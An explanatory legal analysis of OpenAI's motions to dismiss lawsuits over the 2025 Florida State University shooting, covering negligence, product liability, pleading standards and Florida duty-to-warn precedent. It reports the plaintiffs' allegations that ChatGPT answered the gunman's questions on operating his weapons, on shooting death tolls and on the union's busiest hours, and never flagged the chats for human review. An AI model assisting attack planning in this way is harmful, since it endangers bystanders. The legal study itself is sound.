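# OpenAI's request to dismiss the Florida State University shooting lawsuits

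## The shooting, the ChatGPT conversations and the lawsuits

In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss amended lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The plaintiffs allege that a student planned the attack with ChatGPT's help, and they want OpenAI to pay for the harm. OpenAI argues that no claim of this kind exists in established law. No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' factual allegations.

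### The shooting and the prosecution

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at Florida State University's student union, a building with food outlets and shops. Chabba was a regional vice president of Aramark, a food-service company that supplied the university. Morales was the university's campus dining director.

Many of the details come from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow. It sets out her allegations and legal claims, so it is one side's account. According to the complaint, Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, reached a campus parking garage at about 11:00 and spent most of the next hour in or near his car. At about 11:57 he drove to a service road beside the union. His shotgun failed to fire, so he went back to the car for a handgun. He shot and wounded two students on the lawn with it, then went inside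 and used it to kill Chabba and, in the bookstore, Morales. He came out at about noon, and police officers shot, injured and detained him.

The shooting killed two people and wounded between four and six, depending on the account. Joshi gives five wounded. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, an Associated Press report from May 2026, gives six. A Reuters report from the same week, carried by Claims Journal (2026), gives four and attributes the number to the authorities. Ikner faces seven counts of attempted first-degree murder, but these do not establish how many people were wounded, since a person can attempt a murder without hitting anyone.

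Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder. His trial has been delayed more than once, and Chaney (2026) reported a new date of June 2027 in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. The federal court may well rule on OpenAI's request before a jury decides whether Ikner is guilty.

### What Ikner and ChatGPT discussed

The conversations came to light through chat logs that Florida law enforcement obtained. In April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the logs, the state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. The plaintiffs describe several months of use, but the Florida Phoenix, a news outlet, reviewed 13,000 messages that began in March 2024 and ended minutes before the shooting, according to Orlando Weekly. That is an average of more than thirty messages a day for over a year. The complaints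 include a few pages of exchanges, which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

Many of the conversations the plaintiffs' lawyers selected are ordinary. Joshi describes help with homework and workout routines, tips on clothes and dating, and advice when Ikner was deciding to go to FSU. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), written by lawyers for Elizabeth Mall, who was wounded in the shooting, describes the same topics in similar words. Both plaintiffs allege that Ikner wrote about loneliness, bullying, depression and rejection by women, and that ChatGPT's replies were warm and flattering enough for him to feel he had a supportive relationship.

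Both also record replies favorable to OpenAI. When Ikner described his depression, ChatGPT's answer included advice to see a therapist. But the plaintiffs say that he asked about suicide many times, that the replies relied on statistics and on the effects of a suicide on other people, and that they mentioned a suicide hotline only twice. He also asked whether a suicide would make the news in Tallahassee, and then whether the suicide of an FSU student would.

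Ikner also talked with ChatGPT about politics and violence, including Hitler and Nazism, Christian nationalism, the assassination attempts against Donald Trump, and Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City. The plaintiffs allege that in the month before the shooting, he and ChatGPT discussed the school shootings at Columbine, Virginia Tech and the Covenant School in Nashville, as well as a 2014 shooting at FSU.

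Ikner also uploaded photographs of firearms and ammunition, which ChatGPT identified. According to Joshi's complaint, the weapons belonged to Ikner's stepmother. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT also gave him answers about loading and operating the weapons, which ammunition fits which gun, suppressors, and how lethal various shots are.

Ikner also asked ChatGPT how many deaths a school shooting would need to get national attention and when the FSU student union was busiest. These questions matter a great deal to the plaintiffs because they concern an attack more than a weapon. ChatGPT answered both, and gave weekday lunchtimes as the union's busiest period. The attack took place at lunchtime on a weekday.

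According to Joshi and Mall, Ikner used ChatGPT on 17 April, before the attack, to ask about the consequences of a mass shooting at his university, and it described news coverage, political reaction and vigils. He then asked what would happen to the shooter, and ChatGPT described the legal process, sentencing and the prospect of prison. Both women say that ChatGPT neither refused to answer nor passed the conversation to a human reviewer.

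The two complaints differ in places, which is a reason to treat their quotations with some care. Each contains what it presents as ChatGPT's words about a shooting at FSU. The two passages open identically, but the one in Mall's complaint is longer and more specific, and ends with an offer to give Ikner a further breakdown. Unless he asked the question twice, at least one passage is condensed. The plaintiffs also differ on the last minutes before the shooting. Joshi alleges that Ikner parked beside the union and then used ChatGPT to learn how to operate the shotgun, while Mall alleges that he logged off minutes before leaving the garage. Both make their allegations about his use of ChatGPT in the garage "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff believes something but cannot vouch for it first-hand.

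A larger gap in Joshi's and Mall's accounts of the conversations is that neither quotes a message in which Ikner said he was going to shoot anyone. Their case rests on the combination of a lonely student's interest in past massacres, photographs of guns, a question about publicity and a question about crowds at his own university. Joshi argues that "any thinking human" who had read it all would have seen an attack coming, and that ChatGPT either failed to connect these details or was not designed to.

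OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NBC News that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to IBTimes UK's *If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges*. The company has also said, in the Reuters report, that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police when conversations suggest imminent danger.

### The law that the suits draw on

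Most of the claims against OpenAI are of two types, negligence and strict product liability.

Negligence is carelessness for which a court can make someone pay. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect her from harm, and failed to meet it. She also has to show that she suffered a loss and that the failure was a proximate cause of it, meaning a cause close enough to carry liability. Negligence is easy to prove when a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. It is harder to prove when someone other than the defendant caused the harm, and harder still when that person did it on purpose.

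Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Florida's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1976 in West v. Caterpillar Tractor, after a road grader backed into a woman crossing the street, and it allowed bystanders as well as buyers to sue. Joshi's lawyers therefore describe Chabba as a bystander to Ikner's use of ChatGPT. The plaintiff must still show that there was a product and that it was defective.

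The plaintiffs bring both negligence and strict liability claims, and an argument that defeats one kind may not defeat the other. If OpenAI owed the victims no duty of care, the negligence claims fail, but not necessarily the strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. The strict liability claims fail if ChatGPT is not a product, though the ordinary negligence claims may survive.

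OpenAI's request is a motion to dismiss, which a defendant files near the start of a case, before either side has to hand over evidence. The judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, such as the allegation that ChatGPT answered a question about the student union's busy hours, and decides whether they would amount to a claim for which a court can grant relief. The judge can disregard legal conclusions that the alleged facts do not support, such as the statement that OpenAI "breached its duty."

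If a court dismisses a complaint, the plaintiff can sometimes file an amended one that replaces it. Otherwise the suit moves on to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The plaintiff has not proved anything at that point, but discovery is very valuable to her when the dispute is about what a company knew of its product's dangers.

A federal court is hearing these cases, although negligence and product liability are matters of state law. Federal courts can hear a suit between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. This "diversity" jurisdiction is meant to spare an out-of-state party from having to litigate in its opponent's home courts. In Erie Railroad v. Tompkins (1938), the US Supreme Court held that there is no general federal common law, so a federal court in a diversity case follows federal procedure but applies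 state law on liability. Here the plaintiffs plead the law of Florida, where the shooting happened. If Florida's Supreme Court has not decided a question, the federal judge has to predict how that court would decide it.

OpenAI can still raise federal defenses. Joshi and Mall both expect it to invoke Section 230, the US statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that others provide. They argue that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own product and did not come from a third party.

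### Who is suing whom

At least four suits against OpenAI concern the FSU shooting. None of these four is on behalf of Morales's family.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Defendants | Damages sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandana Joshi, for Chabba's estate and family | 10 May 2026 | Eleven OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner | Compensatory, plus punitive on one count |
| Elizabeth Mall | 14 July 2026 | Six OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Compensatory, plus punitive from the companies |
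| Madison Askins | 14 July 2026 | Six OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Compensatory and punitive |
| Reese Gourley | August 2026 | OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies | Includes punitive |

Joshi, Mall and Askins filed their suits in the Tallahassee division of the federal court for the Northern District of Florida. Judging by the initials in the case numbers, the court assigned Joshi's suit to Mark Walker, Mall's to Allen Winsor and Askins's to Robert Hinkle. Unless the court brings the cases together, the three judges could rule differently on nearly the same facts.

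Joshi's complaint has eight counts, or legal claims. Six are against OpenAI alone. They include gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and three counts labeled strict product liability, which are for defective design, failure to warn and "negligent design". The last of these is in substance a negligence claim, since Joshi pleads that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it. She also pleads negligent entrustment, for which the textbook example is lending a car to a drunk driver. Her theory is that OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account and should have done so given what he was typing. The seventh count accuses Ikner of battery.

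The eighth claim, against all the defendants, is for wrongful death under the Florida statute that covers a family's own losses as well as the estate's. Chabba left a wife of eighteen years, a ten-year-old son and a four-year-old daughter. Joshi seeks money for lost support and companionship, for the family's mental suffering, for Chabba's lost earnings, and for medical and funeral costs.

These counts, and Mall's below, are from the original complaints. OpenAI's November motion challenges amended versions.

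Mall's seven counts overlap with Joshi's, but she adds negligent undertaking and aiding and abetting. Her other counts are negligent design, negligent failure to warn, negligent entrustment and two strict liability counts. A negligent undertaking claim rests on the idea that someone who takes on a protective task, even voluntarily, must carry it out carefully. Mall cites OpenAI's published statement that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. She argues that because OpenAI chose to do this, it had to do it competently.

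The aiding and abetting count looks harder to prove, because Mall has to show that OpenAI knew what Ikner intended. She alleges that the company had actual knowledge from the chat logs, or else that it was willfully blind. But she also alleges that ChatGPT failed to escalate the conversations for human review. If no one at OpenAI had read them, her claim of actual knowledge depends on treating text on the company's servers as something the company knew.

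Four of Mall's counts also name Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. She alleges that he directed or approved the decisions about ChatGPT's design and release, and that he overruled or played down safety concerns to speed up launches. Her suit does not name Ikner as a defendant. Whatever her lawyers' reasons, including him would have complicated federal jurisdiction, because he and Mall are both Florida citizens and diversity jurisdiction normally requires that no plaintiff share a state with any defendant. Joshi, who lives in South Carolina, did not have that problem.

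Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is nearly identical to Mall's. Askins is also a Florida citizen injured by Ikner's gunfire, and her complaint describes OpenAI and ChatGPT in the same numbered paragraphs. Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that Gourley, a Pennsylvania resident who was shot in the attack, sued in federal court the following month.

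Joshi's gross negligence count sought punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Mall and Askins sued two months later, and their lawyers have wrongly described those suits as the first to seek such damages. The July filings did expand the demand, since Mall repeats it in count after count. Florida reserves punitive damages for intentional misconduct and for gross negligence, meaning conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety. That standard explains why the Mall and Askins complaints contain so much about commercial pressure and internal warnings at OpenAI, which would be unnecessary in an ordinary negligence case.

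Mall also alleges that in the summer of 2025, after she was hurt, OpenAI staff met to discuss about ten users whose conversations concerned extreme violence or mass shootings, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them to the authorities. One of those users later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mall concedes that the meeting came too late to have affected her case, but offers it as evidence of the company's state of mind. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew or did about Ikner before 17 April.

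Some websites have mistakenly linked seven lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada to the FSU shooting. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reported that victims' families filed them in federal court in California on 29 April 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reported that thirty more complaints followed in San Francisco on 2 September. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deciding not to alert the police to a user's violent conversations, whereas Joshi's central complaint is that OpenAI's systems never brought Ikner's conversations to a human reviewer.

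## What OpenAI asked the court to do

OpenAI first moved to dismiss one of the FSU suits, Joshi's, in September 2026. It moved to dismiss three suits in October and filed again in November, after plaintiffs amended their complaints.

### The motions so far

In September OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing what Ikner was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a report from the legal news service Law360. The argument about duty is broader, because without a duty it would not matter how much the company knew.

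In her October response, Joshi told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI had probably made a free speech argument in its September motion, though Joshi may have been anticipating one.

Later that month OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that there is no liability for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one". The three suits are most likely Mall's, Askins's and Gourley's, because OpenAI had already moved to dismiss Joshi's.

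In November OpenAI moved to dismiss amended complaints, arguing that established law recognizes no claims of this kind. An amended complaint replaces the original, so a motion against the original normally lapses, and a defendant who still wants the case dismissed has to file again. Under Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can amend once without permission within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss. The survivors' suits fit that timetable well. It is less clear whether Joshi amended her complaint, since she answered the September motion by defending it as it stood. By November she would probably have needed consent from OpenAI or the judge to amend. If she did not amend, the September motion against her suit is still pending.

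News coverage has not described what the plaintiffs changed. Plaintiffs in their position usually add facts that answer the motion, such as further messages from the chat logs. In Florida's federal courts, they often also revise complaints to avoid "shotgun pleadings", which include complaints that accuse a group of defendants without saying which of them did what. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, is unusually hostile to such pleadings, and they are a risk for anyone suing six or eleven OpenAI companies at once. OpenAI probably kept its earlier arguments in November, but the published summaries of its reasoning concern the September and October motions.

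No report suggests that the court has joined the cases. Rule 42 would allow it, since they share chat logs and many legal questions. A judge can also hold one hearing for several cases without joining them. OpenAI addressed three suits together in October, which suggests that at least those three are proceeding together. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and Altman, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first such suit by a state.

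As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a hearing or a ruling on any of the motions. The court may never hold a hearing, because federal judges often decide motions to dismiss on the written arguments alone.

### How a judge tests a complaint

Rule 12(b)(6) lets a defendant seek dismissal for "failure to state a claim upon which relief can be granted". For fifty years, plaintiffs could pass this test easily. In Conley v. Gibson (1957), the US Supreme Court said a complaint should survive unless the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle him to relief, and some lower courts took this almost literally. The Supreme Court later tightened the test in two cases.

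In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the big regional phone companies of illegally agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. But the facts they alleged showed only that each company had stayed out of the others' territories, which it might have done for its own business reasons. The Supreme Court held that a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face", and that this complaint did not have enough.

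Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009) extended the test to all federal civil suits. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim whom the authorities had held in harsh conditions in New York after the September 11 attacks, sued the former attorney general and the director of the FBI. He alleged that they had approved his treatment because of his religion, race and national origin. The Court ruled against him 5–4 and set out the method judges now use. Judges first set aside statements that only assert legal conclusions or recite the elements of a claim. They then take the remaining facts as true and ask whether those facts make the defendant's liability plausible. Liability does not have to be probable at this stage, but it has to be more than merely possible.

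Joshi's and Mall's original complaints contain both facts and legal conclusions. The claim that the attack was foreseeable is hard to classify. It sounds like a fact, but a judge will probably want the messages to support it.

The phrase "upon information and belief" might also be a problem for the plaintiffs. In Mann v. Palmer (2013), the Eleventh Circuit said that judges need not accept allegations that rest merely on information and belief. Joshi and Mall originally used that phrasing to plead what Ikner did with ChatGPT in the garage. Courts elsewhere are often more lenient when the defendant holds the evidence. The plaintiffs can already quote from the logs, so they may be able to avoid the problem by replacing a belief about what Ikner typed with the message itself.

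OpenAI generally cannot use a motion to dismiss to present its own version of events. It has offered more context in the Tumbler Ridge suits in California, where it has filed a similar motion. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI accused those plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and had suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures could be useful evidence at trial, but a judge would normally ignore them when deciding a motion to dismiss.

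As an exception, the judge can read all of a document that is central to a complaint if nobody disputes its authenticity. If the document contradicts the plaintiff's description, the judge usually relies on the document. So OpenAI could try to put Ikner's full chat logs before the Florida court. This would be risky for the company because the 13,000 messages might contain worse passages than the ones the plaintiffs chose. But the logs would show which complaint, if either, correctly quotes ChatGPT's answer about a shooting at FSU.

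### Unrecognized claims and thin ones

A complaint can fail because the law does not recognize that kind of claim (lawyers say the claim is not "cognizable") or because the plaintiff has too few facts to support a claim that the law does recognize (the claim is not "plausible"). The difference matters to a plaintiff considering whether to amend the complaint.

Jews for Jesus v. Rapp (2008) is a Florida example of a claim that was not cognizable. Edith Rapp sued a religious organization over a newsletter that she said falsely reported she had adopted its beliefs. One of her claims was for "false light", a form of invasion of privacy that many states recognize. Florida's Supreme Court declined to recognize it, largely because it overlapped with defamation but lacked some of defamation's safeguards for speech. The false light claim would therefore have failed even if Rapp had added more facts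 about the newsletter and its readers.

Elon Musk's company xAI had the opposite problem when it sued OpenAI over trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged enough facts. Two of its employees had copied source code to their own devices, and xAI asserted that OpenAI urged them to do it without giving facts that suggested so. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reported that Judge Rita Lin found "no nonconclusory allegations that permit a reasonable inference of inducement" by OpenAI. xAI's lawyers objected that they could not have such evidence before discovery.

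Lin had dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI filed a new complaint in March, which OpenAI also moved to dismiss. Lin thought the new allegations described "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking recruits about past projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In June she dismissed the case without leave to amend. xAI had still "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, in the words of Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025). The suit would probably have survived if xAI had cited an email in which an OpenAI recruiter asked for the code.

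The FSU plaintiffs have one advantage over xAI because they already have the messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. They know much less about what happened inside OpenAI. How much amending their complaint can help depends on which of OpenAI's earlier arguments they are trying to answer.

| OpenAI's argument | Month | Could more facts answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| It could not have known Ikner's plan | September | Yes, for example more explicit messages, or signs that its systems had flagged him |
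| It had no duty to warn | September | Only if the duty depends on facts such as what OpenAI knew or undertook to do |
| There is no liability for criminal use of factual information | October | Perhaps, if the facts show that ChatGPT did more than inform |
| ChatGPT is not a product | October | Probably not, if the court treats the question as one of law |
| ChatGPT is not defective | October | Yes, for example facts about a safer design that OpenAI could have used |

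OpenAI argued in November that established law recognizes no such claims, the ground on which a victory would be hardest to undo. If a judge found that Florida law has no such claim, OpenAI could cite the ruling against every later plaintiff injured by a ChatGPT user, though other judges would not have to follow it. A ruling that a complaint alleged too few facts would apply only to that complaint.

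The plaintiffs' obvious answer is that negligence and strict product liability are well-established claims and only the technology is new. Both descriptions are fair, since negligence is centuries old but Florida's Supreme Court has never decided whether the maker of a chatbot can be negligent toward people whom a user attacks. Much therefore depends on how narrowly the judge describes the claim before looking for precedent.

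Some courts are reluctant to dismiss a new theory before anyone has gathered evidence. In Electrical Construction v. Maeda Pacific (1985), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, said it was better to test new theories against actual facts than against a plaintiff's suppositions. The decision helps the FSU plaintiffs only a little, because it does not bind federal courts in Florida, it is older than Twombly, and federal judges are usually wary of extending state law.

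### What the court could decide

A judge who dismisses a whole suit can do so "with prejudice", which means that the plaintiff cannot bring the claim again. Under Rule 15, judges should freely let plaintiffs amend their complaints, but they can refuse if a new version would be futile, as it would be if Florida law did not recognize the claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers also have to ask for permission, because the Eleventh Circuit held in Wagner v. Daewoo (2002) that a judge need not offer it to a plaintiff who has a lawyer and never requested it. Plaintiffs who have already amended once will find it harder to get permission again.

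Even a dismissal without prejudice could be final for some claims. Florida cut its time limit for negligence suits from four years to two in 2023, so a new negligence suit over the shooting would normally have to be filed by April 2027.

A split result is quite possible when a complaint has seven or eight counts. In Millette v. OpenAI, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Davila, 2025) dismissed three state-law claims with prejudice and let a direct copyright infringement claim continue. The plaintiffs had not opposed the dismissal, so the order only shows how a partial dismissal works. A closer comparison is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother sued another chatbot company in a different Florida federal court over her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 the court granted part of the motion to dismiss but let the negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed (*How US Courts Are Shaping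 the Legal Framework for AI*). The parties later agreed to settle.

Losing some counts might not limit the FSU plaintiffs' discovery much. If Mall lost her aiding and abetting count but kept one negligence claim against OpenAI, she could still demand many of the same documents. She could ask whether OpenAI's systems flagged Ikner's account, whether a human reviewer saw any of it, and how the company had tested ChatGPT's answers about violence. She probably has none of this information yet. In Chudasama v. Mazda (1997), the Eleventh Circuit said that judges should resolve motions to dismiss like OpenAI's before discovery begins.

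If a claim survived the motion to dismiss, OpenAI would file an answer admitting or denying each allegation. After discovery and before any trial, it could ask for summary judgment, in which the judge looks at evidence instead of allegations. The judge would end the case at that stage if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on that evidence.

### Appeals and Florida's Supreme Court

A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal right away to the Eleventh Circuit, which will decide the legal questions afresh. If OpenAI lost, it would normally have to wait to appeal, because a ruling that lets a case continue is not a final decision. It could ask the trial judge to certify that the ruling involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The Eleventh Circuit could still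 refuse to hear the appeal. A ruling that Florida's negligence law covers chatbot makers in this situation would be a good candidate for such an early appeal.

Joshi is also suing Ikner, so her case would stay open even if the judge dismissed every claim against OpenAI. She could not appeal at that point unless the judge entered a separate final judgment for OpenAI under Rule 54(b). Mall and Askins originally sued only OpenAI companies and Altman. If they have not added other defendants, they could appeal as soon as they had lost against all of those they sued. The Eleventh Circuit may therefore hear a survivor's case before Joshi's.

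The Eleventh Circuit could predict how Florida's Supreme Court would rule or ask that court directly. Florida's constitution lets a federal appeals court send the state's Supreme Court a question of Florida law if the answer would determine the case and there is no controlling precedent from the state's Supreme Court. Federal trial judges cannot use this procedure, so Walker, Winsor and Hinkle have to make their own predictions. Florida was the first state to create such a procedure, by statute in 1945.

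To refer a question, the appeals judges write out the facts and the issue and put the appeal on hold. The Florida Supreme Court can decline to answer. If it accepts, the parties argue the question there, and the Eleventh Circuit then applies the answer to the case.

Florida's Supreme Court can take years to answer a question from a federal court, and its answer can be broader than the question. In Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan, the Eleventh Circuit asked in 2010 whether an insurance broker could rely on a rule that restricts negligence suits over purely financial losses. Florida's Supreme Court answered in 2013 by limiting the rule to product liability cases, which affected far more people than insurance brokers. If the Eleventh Circuit asked whether OpenAI owed a duty to the people Ikner shot, the answer might also apply well beyond chatbots.

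## Whether OpenAI owed a duty to people its user might harm

OpenAI's broadest argument against the negligence claims is that it owed no duty of care to the people shot at FSU. Duty is a question of law, so a judge can decide it from the complaints alone.

### Two accounts of what OpenAI did

In September OpenAI told the court that it had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported. A defendant in Florida usually reaches that conclusion in these steps:

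1. People ordinarily have no legal duty to control what someone else does, or to warn those he might hurt.
2. Courts make exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, such as a jailer's with a prisoner.
3. A chatbot company has no such relationship with its users, whose behavior it cannot control, or with the strangers they attack.
4. OpenAI therefore had no duty to stop Ikner or to report him.

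The first step rests on old and sometimes harsh law, under which a passer-by who watches a stranger drown is normally not negligent, even if they could easily have thrown a rope.

The plaintiffs' best response is to accept this rule but deny that OpenAI was a passer-by. They argue that anyone who creates a foreseeable danger must take reasonable care over it, and that OpenAI created one by releasing a chatbot that would answer Ikner as ChatGPT did. Joshi's *Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT's design "created an obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public". Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* alleges that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the risk to "innocent bystanders" as well as users. Bakari Sellers, one of Joshi's lawyers, spoke of "the duty owed to the American public", according to News From The States.

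Florida has good precedent for both arguments. A case about a buried power cable supports the plaintiffs, and a case about a psychiatrist supports OpenAI.

### Creating a zone of risk

Thomas McCain was digging with a mechanical trencher when its blade hit one of Florida Power's underground cables. A company employee had marked where he could safely dig, and there was some evidence that he was inside a marked area. A jury awarded him $175,000 after reducing the damages for his own carelessness. An appeals court threw out the verdict because it thought the injury unforeseeable. Florida's Supreme Court reinstated the verdict in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992).

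The justices thought the appeals court had confused two uses of foreseeability. For duty, a judge asks only whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", meaning a general threat of harm to others. Whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular injury is part of proximate cause, which a jury usually decides. If the defendant more likely than not created such a zone, a judge cannot find that there was no duty.

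McCain helps the plaintiffs because it bases the duty on the defendant's own conduct and does not require a special relationship. Plaintiffs also do not need a statute or an earlier case about the same danger, which is a decent answer to OpenAI's November argument that established law recognizes no such claims. The court counted Florida Power's extensive precautions as evidence that the company understood the risk, and the plaintiffs could use OpenAI's published safety measures in the same way.

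The live cable in McCain's case was dangerous to anyone who cut into it, and nobody in that case committed a crime. ChatGPT is harmless in most of its uses, and the danger at FSU depended on a gunman's decision to kill. Taken literally, the zone-of-risk test would impose a duty on the makers of almost anything that criminals find useful, including maps and phones. But the court also said that the duty grows with the risk, so a judge could find that OpenAI owed a duty, but a light one.

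Florida's Supreme Court has also found that a person owed a duty of care when someone else committed the violence. Appellate Strategist, a legal blog, describes a 2014 decision about three men who had been drinking together. One of them, Reider, blocked Dorsey from leaving an altercation, which allowed the third man to hit Dorsey from behind with a weapon. The court held that Reider owed Dorsey a duty of care.

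Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997) is more useful to the plaintiffs because the defendant was a business. Thomas Knapp had drunk a great deal of whiskey and beer when he bought a rifle at K-Mart, and his handwriting was so poor that the clerk filled in a form for him. He then shot and paralyzed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen. Florida's Supreme Court allowed her claim for negligent entrustment, which Joshi and Mall both plead.

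Unlike K-Mart's clerk, who handed a gun to a buyer in front of him, OpenAI gave Ikner access to a chatbot. According to Joshi, the guns came from Ikner's stepmother. Negligent entrustment also traditionally concerns a physical thing, such as a car or a rifle, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that letting someone keep an account is similar enough to entrusting them with an object.

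### The psychiatrist who did not warn

OpenAI's best Florida precedent is *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). In May 1986, Lawrence Blaylock, a voluntary outpatient of the psychiatrist Milton Burglass, shot and killed Wayne Boynton Jr. Boynton's parents sued Burglass for failing to warn their son, his family or the police. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of their suit with prejudice, even though it assumed that Blaylock had made an actual, specific threat against Boynton. The FSU plaintiffs have quoted no such threat from Ikner's messages.

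The Boyntons had asked the court to follow California. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a university patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The clinicians had told the police and tried to have the patient committed, according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, but they had not warned Tarasoff.

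Judge Jorgenson, who wrote the main opinion in Boynton, thought such a duty made no sense unless the psychiatrist could control the patient. Burglass, the psychiatrist, could not control an outpatient. In *Santa Cruz v Northwest Dade Community Health Center Inc* (1991), the court applied the same idea to a clinic. It explained that a defendant who "takes charge" of a dangerous person is one who has the right and duty to control him, as a hospital does with a committed inpatient. OpenAI could have closed Ikner's account but could not have kept him off campus.

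Jorgenson also thought that psychiatrists were too poor at predicting violence for courts to hold them responsible for their predictions. OpenAI can argue that if a doctor who has examined a patient can't reliably predict violence, a company that has never met its user should not have to.

Boynton is somewhat weaker than its later influence suggests. Only five of the eleven judges who heard the case supported Jorgenson's reasoning. Two others agreed with the result because of the confidentiality rules in force in 1986, and declined to say what the law should be after Florida changed those rules in 1988. The other four dissented, and Chief Judge Schwartz wrote for them that control was irrelevant because the parents were blaming Burglass for his own silence about a known danger.

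The decision also came four months before McCain, so the plaintiffs could argue that the zone-of-risk test has superseded it, but Florida's appeals courts haven't treated it that way. In 1997 the judges in *Green v. Ross* followed Jorgenson, while admitting that the choice between his view and Schwartz's "depends upon judicial philosophy". In *Mental Health Care, Inc. v. Stuart* (2005), the Second District Court of Appeal reversed a judgment for an injured plaintiff because a case manager who provided non-custodial care had no duty to warn a psychiatric hospital's nurses about a client.

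A suit over the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, is even closer to the FSU cases. The gunman had been an outpatient of Henderson Behavioral Health, a mental health provider, until December 2016. The parents of Meadow Pollack, one of the students he killed, sued Henderson for failing to warn people about him, and a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim in 2020. The law firm RumbergerKirk explains in *4th DCA Affirms Mental Healthcare Providers Owe No Legal Duty to Warn* that the parents relied on Pate v. Threlkel, in which Florida's Supreme Court used McCain to extend a doctor's duty to the children of a patient with an inheritable disease. The appeals court distinguished Pate because a doctor knows that a patient's children exist, while a therapist cannot know whom a patient will attack unless the patient identifies the target.

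Joshi and the survivors must overcome the Parkland decision, because the federal judges hearing their cases should normally follow Florida's intermediate appeals courts on Florida law unless there is good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. The plaintiffs can point out that Ikner asked about a particular building, which narrows the group of possible victims. They can also argue that Henderson treated its patient, whereas ChatGPT gave Ikner information he could use in an attack.

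Maderal Byrne (2026), a Florida law firm, describes a more encouraging ruling for the plaintiffs. A mother had brought her adult son to a hospital and warned the staff about him, and the court applied the zone-of-risk test to the hospital's duty to protect visitors from a violent patient. Hospitals, however, have more control over their own premises than OpenAI has over the FSU campus.

Even California's rule might not help the plaintiffs much. In 1980 California's Supreme Court held that a county had a duty to warn about a dangerous person's release only if that person had threatened a specific, identifiable victim. Ikner threatened nobody by name in the messages quoted in the complaints. The plaintiffs would also have to prove more than a duty to win. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 U.S. appellate cases on the subject and only six verdicts for plaintiffs.

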